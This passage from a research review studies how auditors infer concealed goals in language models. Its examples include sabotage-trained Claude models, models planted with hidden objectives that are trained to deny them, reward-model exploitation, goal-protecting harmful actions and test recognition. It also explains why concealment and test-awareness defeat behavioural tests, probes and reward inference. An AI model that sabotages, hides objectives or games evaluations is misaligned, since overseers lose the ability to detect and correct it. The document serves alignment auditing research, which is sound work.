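R1 often wrote in its reasoning that it was the same model as the note's author and should therefore be consistent. Replacing each such sentence as soon as R1 wrote it reduced concealment to 33%, which suggests that these sentences had some influence. A simpler possible explanation for part of the effect is that R1 was following an example, since according to the note, the earlier copy had answered "no" to the same question.

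Questions like these have no known answers to check results against. *Model Incrimination* (2026), which studies six such scenes, recommends reading the model's reasoning for hypotheses, testing them by changing the environment, and trusting a conclusion only when independent experiments support it. The edits and the forced ranking both indicate that ethics mattered to Kimi K2.5, so the evidence for that is good by this standard, but the evidence for any precise account of its motives is weaker.

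### Weighing a goal against a harm

If a model has something like preferences, what it will do for one goal should help predict what it will do for another. Infants who see a circle jump higher barriers for one target than for another seem to expect this of the circle. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tested this prediction in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older model with public weights.

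They wrote 14 goals and 18 harmful acts. The model first compared the goals in pairs, judging which would be worse to lose, and then compared the harms in pairs, judging which was more severe. From these answers, the researchers gave each goal an importance $G_i$ and each harm a severity $H_j$. They then combined the two lists into 252 dilemmas, in which the model could keep its goal only by committing the harm, and fitted

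$$\log\frac{P(\text{harm})}{P(\text{refusal})} \approx \alpha + \beta_G G_i - \beta_H H_j.$$

This has the same form as the softmax rule for two options, with importance and severity together forming the difference in value. It explained about 56% of the variation in dilemmas left out of the fit, while importance alone explained 23% and severity alone 30%. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm added very little.

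The comparisons never paired a goal with a harm, so the result does more than restate the model's answers. It also complicates the distinction between assigned and intrinsic goals. The prompt assigned the goal but did not specify how much harm was acceptable in pursuing it. That weighting presumably came from training, and it was consistent enough to predict the model's choices in new combinations of goals and harms.

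But the way the researchers presented a dilemma had a large effect on what the model did. In 94 of the dilemmas, set in short fictional scenes, the average probability of harm was 37.5% when the model chose between two labels. The model committed the harm in 47.8% of responses when it described its next action in words, and in 73.8% when it had to call a software tool. In a simulated mailbox, the rate was 45.3% if the prompt stated that only the harmful act would save the goal. The rate fell to 25.4% if the model had to work that out from open messages, and to 2.8% if it also had to find the messages.

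A safety test that reported only the 2.8% would make the model look well behaved. Jaipersaud and Creager avoid this by splitting the rate in two:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm or refusal}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{harm or refusal}).$$

In 84% of the mailbox runs, the model neither did the harm nor refused to, often because it never reached a decision. It did the harm in roughly one in six of the runs where it reached one. A more capable model might find the messages more often, so the low overall rate of harm offers little reassurance about what such a model would do.

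### Predicting the effect of an edit

Most of these experiments began with researchers looking for a particular behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated the search with a system called CHIVE. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, many from real conversations, and a second model picks out surprising responses. An AI agent then makes 5 to 15 edits to each prompt, collects new responses and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

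In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, with inputs named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first input, rounds down and adds the second, so inputs of 10 and 2 give whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. It made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses when the inputs were called "a" and "b", so the original names had evidently misled it.

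Karvonen and colleagues judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the next edit to a conversation will do. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some versions of the test, Claude could also use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the feature of the conversation that the edit would change, but almost never connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

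As in the grid experiment, finding information in a model was easier than showing that the model acts on it. According to the researchers' post about CHIVE, many claims about a model's beliefs depend on showing that those beliefs affect its actions. For example, saying that a model bypassed its permissions because it thought this was legitimate suggests that it would not have done so otherwise.

The experiments also tested whether a model can predict what affects its behaviour better than an outsider can. Training on CHIVE's results made models much better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, but no better than Opus 4.8, which only read the conversation. Another model trained on the same data predicted these changes just as well. A model's statement that it would have acted the same way without some feature is therefore a prediction to check, and it shouldn't be trusted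 more because the model is describing itself.

These findings all concern behaviour with fairly simple causes. The researchers filtered out cases where small edits changed the behaviour for no apparent reason, and most of the remaining cases were mundane. Tools that read the model's internal activity might do better on more deliberate behaviour, such as planning to deceive a grader.

### Goals or triggers?

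A sceptic could accept every result above and still doubt that any of these models has a goal. Misleading names trigger a mistake, a model makes a few stray moves towards a key, and a request for a tool call raises the rate of harm. Perhaps a dramatic conflict triggers misbehaviour in the same way, because stories with such conflicts usually go on to include misbehaviour.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on humanlike misbehaviour often fails to rule out such explanations, as well as unclear instructions and role-play. They ask for evidence that matches the claim, but don't reject the research. Showing that a behaviour occurs takes less evidence than showing what inside the model causes it.

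They also found that the measured rate of misaligned answers can depend heavily on the AI judge and scoring rule. When they rescored the same responses with different judges and rules, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Gupta and colleagues were studying a different kind of misbehaviour, but most of the experiments with open-ended scenes rely on AI judges too. Comparing two versions of a scene with the same judge reduces this problem, as long as the judge's errors don't depend on what the researchers changed.

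Sensitivity to context is not by itself evidence that an agent lacks a goal. People who would take painful shocks for a stranger in one experiment walked away in another, and their concern may have been real both times. If an agent's behaviour never changed, an observer would have nothing to predict. Whether the changes count against a goal depends on whether they follow the consequences of the act or only the wording of the scene.

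The evidence on that question is mixed. The best support for the sceptic is that action efficacy had a small effect, while asking for a tool call had a large one even though it changed nothing about what was at stake. The tradeoff between goals and harms is evidence against the sceptic, because a trigger for each dilemma would not explain why separate judgments of a goal's importance and a harm's severity predict new combinations. The experiment in which Claude models labelled transcripts of refusals is too, because the rate of wrong labels fell sharply when a single sentence reversed the consequence of a label.

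Efficacy might have mattered more if the scenes had stated it as plainly as that sentence did. An experimenter could write two scenes with the same conflict and the same threat, say outright in one that the act will fail, and check that the model has understood. Suppose the model then misbehaves only when the act would work, and does so across scenes that share little wording. The sceptic's trigger would then have to be the prospect of bringing about the outcome. An agent that responds to that prospect has a goal in the predictive sense, whatever internal process produces the response.

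## Finding objectives that a model conceals

Most of the tests described so far assume that an agent with a goal will act on it when it gets the chance. A model with a hidden objective, which is a goal it pursues but does not disclose, may not do so. The list of candidate goals may also omit the true one because the tester never thought of it. The goal may affect behaviour only in rare conditions that no test creates. A model that recognizes a test may also act as a harmless model would.

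### When both kinds of model pass

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful hidden objective ($C$, for concealing) and a 90% chance that it is harmless ($N$). The tester gives it an opportunity to do harm, and the model declines. As in inverse planning, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

$$\frac{P(C\mid\text{pass})}{P(N\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(C)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid C)}{P(\text{pass}\mid N)}.$$

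The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If a concealing model recognizes and passes every test, both probabilities in the ratio are 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 9. After $n$ such tests the combined ratio is $1^n = 1$, so even a thousand passes leave the probability at 10%. The odds also stay the same if both kinds of model fail equally often.

Tests become informative when the concealing model sometimes fails to recognize them. Suppose it recognizes 90% of tests and does harm in half of the rest. It then passes 95% of tests. If a harmless model passes them all, each pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95. Fifty passes multiply the odds of a hidden objective by $0.95^{50}\approx 0.077$, which lowers a prior probability of 10% to about 0.8%.

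That calculation treats the fifty tests as independent. If they all come from the same software, they may share a cue, so the model may recognize all of them or none. If there is a 90% chance that it recognizes them all, fifty passes reduce the probability only to about 9%. Varying the tests can therefore help more than adding similar ones.

If a model acts on its objective only under rare conditions, such as those met by one prompt in 10,000, a thousand clean answers to random prompts also leave the probability at about 9%.

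In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe a model trained to sabotage that acted as a harmless model would. It was one of several versions of Claude they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. In one test, an employee with no authority to do so ordered it to release another AI model outside the company. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned its goal of sabotage and considered that the order might be a test and that refusing might build trust. It checked the rules and refused. The reasoning revealed the model's goal, which could not have been inferred from the refusal alone.

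### A model with a known secret

To test whether an audit can uncover a hidden objective, researchers need a model whose objective they already know. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model's objective concerns reward models, AI systems that score a language model's answers during training.

Marks and colleagues trained the model to believe that reward models have 52 biases, all of them fictional. They also trained it to exploit these biases and never to admit this when asked. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) list many of the biases in *Diff Mining*. One supposed bias is that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate is completely inappropriate. Another is that they prefer answers to maths questions that reassure the user that maths can be difficult. A recipe with chocolate in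 it does not look like an attempt to please a grader, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that outside reviewers cannot detect the exploitation from the answers alone because the biases are invented.

Four teams then audited the model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only chat with the model. Because only one team lacked this access, the comparison is weak evidence that access made the difference.

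AI auditors can repeat the game many times, but human teams can't once they know the answer. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found the objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Combining the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to success, which fits the human audit. Anthropic used this game while developing the agents, so the rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

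Kocher and colleagues found a way to generate hypotheses without creating any particular scene. A language model gives every possible next token, a word or part of a word, a score called a logit. They ran the fine-tuned model and the original one on the same text and computed

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{original}}(x),$$

the change in the score of token $v$ after text $x$. Then they counted which tokens most often had the largest increases. On a public replication of Marks's model, the top four were forms of "AI", "Kotlin" (a programming language in one of the biases) came fifth, and "chocolate" eighth. The list included words related to at least a third of the 52 biases.

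The text did not have to concern recipes or reward models, so this method partly avoids the problems of rare conditions and recognized tests. It requires the original model for comparison, and it produces a list of words, so an auditor who sees "chocolate" still has to work out that the model adds chocolate to recipes, and why.

### How help and obstruction could test this objective

Interventions could help explain why a model suggests chocolate in a mushroom risotto. The proposed tests in the following table compare three explanations. Nobody appears to have run these tests on Marks's model.

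| Change | Wants high scores from reward models | Adds chocolate from habit | Thinks chocolate improves the dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obstruct:** the user can't eat chocolate | Leaves it out, and may exploit another supposed bias | May add it anyway | Leaves it out |
| **Help:** the answer will get the top score whatever it contains | Has no reason to add it | Adds it | Adds it |
| **Reverse the consequence:** reward models now penalize chocolate | Leaves it out | Adds it | Adds it |
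| **Offer a new means:** reward models now favour fennel | Adds fennel | Adds only chocolate | Adds only chocolate |

If a model's goal is high scores, chocolate is a means to them. Guaranteeing the score removes the reason to pursue chocolate, much as giving Suzie her own concert tickets removed any reason to court Frank. Reversing the consequence is modelled on the experiment in which Claude models labelled transcripts of refusals and one sentence changed what the labels would lead to.

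The fennel test is probably the best of the four, because a model that had merely learned 52 separate habits would have none involving fennel. But an ordinary model might also add fennel because a document mentioned it, so the auditor would have to give the same documents to a model without the planted objective. Suppose Marks's model added fennel to 60% of recipes and the ordinary model to 10%. The likelihood ratio would be 6 for one fennel recipe and 36 for two independent ones, enough to raise the probability that a model has the planted objective from 10% to 80%.

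The model learned not to admit its objective, and it might also stop pursuing it whenever reward models come up. Its answers would then look ordinary, and these tests would miss the objective. To check for this, an auditor could add a document that mentions reward models without describing what they reward. If chocolate then became rarer in the answers, the mention itself would have changed the model's behaviour, which would be worth investigating.

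Like Frank, the auditor has to think of the true goal before testing for it. An auditor who only wondered whether the model likes chocolate would not have thought to change the grader.

### Audits of many planted behaviours

A single planted objective can't show which auditing methods work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models for AuditBench. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or trying to make the user emotionally attached. They trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess it.

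An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The investigator succeeded if any guess was right, a generous standard. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

| What the investigator had in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that generates many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
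| A tool that has the model write many of the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A tool that generates many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools relied on a second AI model to produce varied prompts. When the investigator had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with conversation alone. In two-thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the investigator never used it.

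One hidden behaviour shows why variety matters. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. An investigator can see this only if it claims to work at Anthropic, and it rarely found the behaviour through conversation alone. When a tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

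Investigators often failed to identify a concealed objective even when they had the evidence. For example, one model's answers became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery. They could easily have checked the right hypothesis if they had thought of it.

Success also depended on how the models learned to behave and to conceal. Across all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing their behaviour and received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. On this group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a related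 pattern for models with planted biases about race, age or gender. The more often a model put its bias into words, the more often an auditor without access to its internals found it (correlation 0.79).

Researchers also have to check that a planted behaviour is present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them, and only seven passed. A model passed if it showed its supposed behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. An auditor who finds nothing in one of the other six may be partly right, so success rates on such models can understate what auditors can find.

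The same model can get different audit results depending on what the auditor knows beforehand. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, studied Petri, a system in which one AI model invents a scene for the model under test and others score what happens. They were looking for reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score on a scale from 1 to 10 rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of how the target had behaved on a related test. Across pairings, most of the effect remained when the auditor got a short summary of that test instead of the records. In another pairing, giving the auditor real code to make its scenes more realistic lowered the average from 4.8 to 1.3. A low score may therefore mean that the auditor didn't know what to look for.

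Treutlein and colleagues gave their auditor this advantage. A researcher at Anthropic received about 2,100 transcripts of five models from an automated system and had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He identified all three saboteurs, giving each a probability above 97% of being one, and gave the two benign models less than 50%. The automated system's own reports clearly flagged only one saboteur. The system had detected sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it averaged and summarized thousands of them.

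This is good evidence that the audit can catch sabotage that a model makes little effort to hide. It doesn't show whether the audit would catch a concealed objective, since Treutlein and colleagues did not train the models to evade the audit or to recognize tests. The auditor also knew that he was looking for sabotage, so his list of possible goals included the true one from the start.

### Inferring rewards from a language model's answers

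Inverse reinforcement learning should depend less on the auditor's guesses, because it searches a family of reward functions. Three recent papers apply it to language models whose training reward the researchers knew.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, treat an answer as a single choice in response to a prompt. They took models before and after training to avoid toxic language, and collected an answer from each to the same prompts. They then looked for a reward function that favours the trained model's answer $o^+$ over the original model's answer $o^-$:

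$$P(o^+\succ o^-\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha\,\theta\cdot[\phi(o^+)-\phi(o^-)]\right)}.$$

Here $\phi$ turns a text into a list of numbers, $\theta$ gives each number a weight in the reward, and $\alpha$ is the rationality parameter. The formula is the softmax rule for two options. The method starts with a broad probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it in five rounds, each with new pairs of answers.

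In a model with about a billion parameters, the distribution narrowed in every round, and the inferred reward became better at picking out the trained model's answers. A toxicity classifier had supplied the true reward in training. Bou and colleagues then used the inferred reward to train the original model again. Training with the first round's reward produced broken, repetitive text that avoided toxic words, but rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The method also worked to some extent for helpfulness, where the inferred reward chose the right answer in about 73% of pairs.

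The distribution can still narrow around a wrong answer if $\phi$ leaves out something the model's objective depends on, just as inverse planning can assign a high probability to a wrong goal when the true one is not on its list. Bou and colleagues also report that updating in rounds narrowed the distribution far more than a single update did, though accuracy was similar. With exact calculations, the same data would give the same distribution either way, so the extra narrowing must come from additional data or from their approximation.

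*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on pairs that the inferred reward gets wrong or scores almost equally. Such pairs are often more informative than easy ones, much as a state worth almost the same as a gamble was in Amin and Singh's experiments. A small model trained on the rewards inferred this way gave toxic answers about 6% of the time, compared with 9% when trained on rewards from standard inverse reinforcement learning and 4% when trained on the true reward.

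Another of their measures gave less encouraging results. They calculated the distance between each inferred reward and the true one after removing differences of scale. A lower distance means a closer match.

| Method | Accuracy score (F1, higher is better) | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (maximum entropy) | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Emphasizes failures found with the true toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
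| Emphasizes failures found from its own uncertainty | 0.802 | 0.822 |

An auditor looking for an unknown objective would have no true labels, so they would have to use the last version, which was the best at telling toxic answers from harmless ones but the furthest from the true reward. Patel and colleagues prove that stricter conditions on the difficult pairs leave fewer possible reward functions, but this does not guarantee that the right one is among them.

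Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, tested their method against five known reward models. Their method sees one answer from a trained model among several from the original model, and learns a reward that picks out the trained model's answer. It relies on the fact that training of this kind ideally produces a model for which

$$R(x,\tau)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{original}}(\tau\mid x)}+c(x).$$

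Here $\tau$ is an answer to the prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives it, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly training kept the model close to the original. The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to $x$. An answer that training made more common must have had a high reward.

The recovered rewards ranked answers much as the true rewards did, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. An AI judge preferred the new models' answers to the original trained model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

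Beigi and colleagues also broke the recovered reward into features and identified the ones responsible for unwanted habits, such as padding answers. This required roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the habit. They acknowledge that this limits the method's use against habits nobody has anticipated.

All three papers studied rewards that changed the models' ordinary answers, and none of the models had learned to conceal anything. A model that concealed its objective perfectly would answer every test prompt just as the original model would. The ratio of probabilities in the formula above would then be 1, its logarithm would be 0, and the recovered reward would be the same for every answer. Someone using the method would conclude that training had given the model no objective.

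### Recognizing a test

A passed test is weaker evidence if the model recognized it as a test, but noticing that a scene is artificial may not be enough to change the model's behaviour. Aditya and Gerson use "evaluation awareness" only for a model that infers what a test measures and adjusts its behaviour to get a certain result. They use "simulation awareness" for a model that notices only that the scene seems unreal. Such a model has no clear way to game the test because it doesn't know which behaviour the testers are looking for.

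Aditya and Gerson checked whether Kimi K2.5 suspected a test, and whether that changed its behavior, in the scene where it was asked to improve an email to investors. The model's reasoning mentioned that the scene might be a test in under 10% of runs. In those runs, it disclosed the company's surveillance work, refused the task or stayed silent at nearly the same rates as in the others. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the model noticed the scene was artificial but did not change its behavior in response.

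The comparison is limited because few runs contained such a remark, and the model may have recognized the test in other runs without writing it down. If it did, the comparison group also included aware runs, which would hide an effect.

Researchers have also intervened more directly by editing remarks about testing into or out of a model's reasoning, with mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which these edits changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which they had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models.

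Developers often publish how frequently a new model mentions being tested, in reports called system cards. Donnelly and colleagues quote figures from one of Anthropic's 2026 system cards that show how misleading this can be:

| UK AISI's results | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

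Someone who saw only the first row would think the newer model recognized fewer tests. Both models are several releases old, but the problem affects any model that developers judge only by its remarks. The second row is also an imperfect measure, because asking a model about testing may make it suspect a test when it hadn't before.

Donnelly and colleagues studied cases where a model recognizes that it is being evaluated but doesn't mention it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judges that it is being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The table shows how often the sign appeared.

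| Prompts | Nothing said about a test | System prompt says it is an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Requests for harmful help (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Agentic misalignment scenes | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The model almost always treated exam questions as tests but rarely treated requests for harmful help that way, although researchers wrote both as tests. So a researcher's label for a set of prompts doesn't show whether a model treats them as tests. In the scenes in the last row, the sign was almost always missing even when the prompt stated outright that they were an evaluation, so its absence there is no evidence that the model was unaware of being evaluated.

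### What measurements inside the model add

A harmless model and one that conceals an objective may differ in their internal activity even when they act alike. If an internal signal appeared in 80% of concealing models and 10% of harmless ones, its likelihood ratio would be 8. Finding it would raise the probability that a model is concealing an objective from 10% to 47%, even if no test of the model's behaviour could distinguish the two kinds. It is difficult to find such a signal and to measure how often it appears in each kind of model.

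Donnelly and colleagues used the section sign to check whether existing methods could detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. They tried ten linear probes, which look for a particular direction in the model's activity, and two kinds of tool that translate the activity into words. They prepared all of these on the original model, so that none could have learned what the sign meant, and used them to read the model's activity from before the sign appeared. None reliably predicted the sign.

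*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares what models represent internally about being tested, what they write about it, and how they respond when researchers alter the representation. These three measures did not match. Similarly, in the grid experiments, information that researchers could read from the model did not always affect its moves. In the Olmo models, which have public checkpoints from every stage of training, a representation of being tested existed before fine-tuning. It grew stronger in the first stage of fine-tuning and then stayed about the same, but altering it had an increasing effect on behaviour as fine-tuning continued.

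Planted objectives have been easier to find in some cases. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models with small additions that made them promote an invented dessert brand, defend Ptolemy's astronomy or insert praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The method ranked internal features by how much more active they were when a model was pursuing its objective than on ordinary prompts. A feature naming the objective ranked first in all six runs. But the researchers knew which prompts would bring out each objective, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to discover them.

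The results from AuditBench are more mixed. In the easiest group of models, tools that read or altered internal activity raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In the groups with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. The tools still helped with some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and using conversation alone, the investigator found this in only 1 of 16 runs. A tool that lists active features directed the investigator towards AI policy, and it then found the scepticism in 8 of 16 runs.

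Pushing a model's activity towards honesty hurt the investigator because the altered models often admitted to misbehaviour they did not engage in, and the investigator wasted effort following up these false confessions. A confession is weak evidence of an objective if a model without that objective would be about as likely to confess, because the likelihood ratio is then close to 1.

Better tools may make concealed objectives easier to find. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested a new version of honesty steering on the AuditBench models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents. With the new version, the investigator found the behaviour in 83% to 91% of runs, compared with 35% to 39% with the original version and 42% to 44% without steering.

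These were the models that investigators already found easier to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planting a behaviour changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a goal that emerges gradually in ordinary training may be spread more widely. An auditor can't yet assume that a signal that reveals a planted objective would appear as often, or at all, in a model that developed one in ordinary training.
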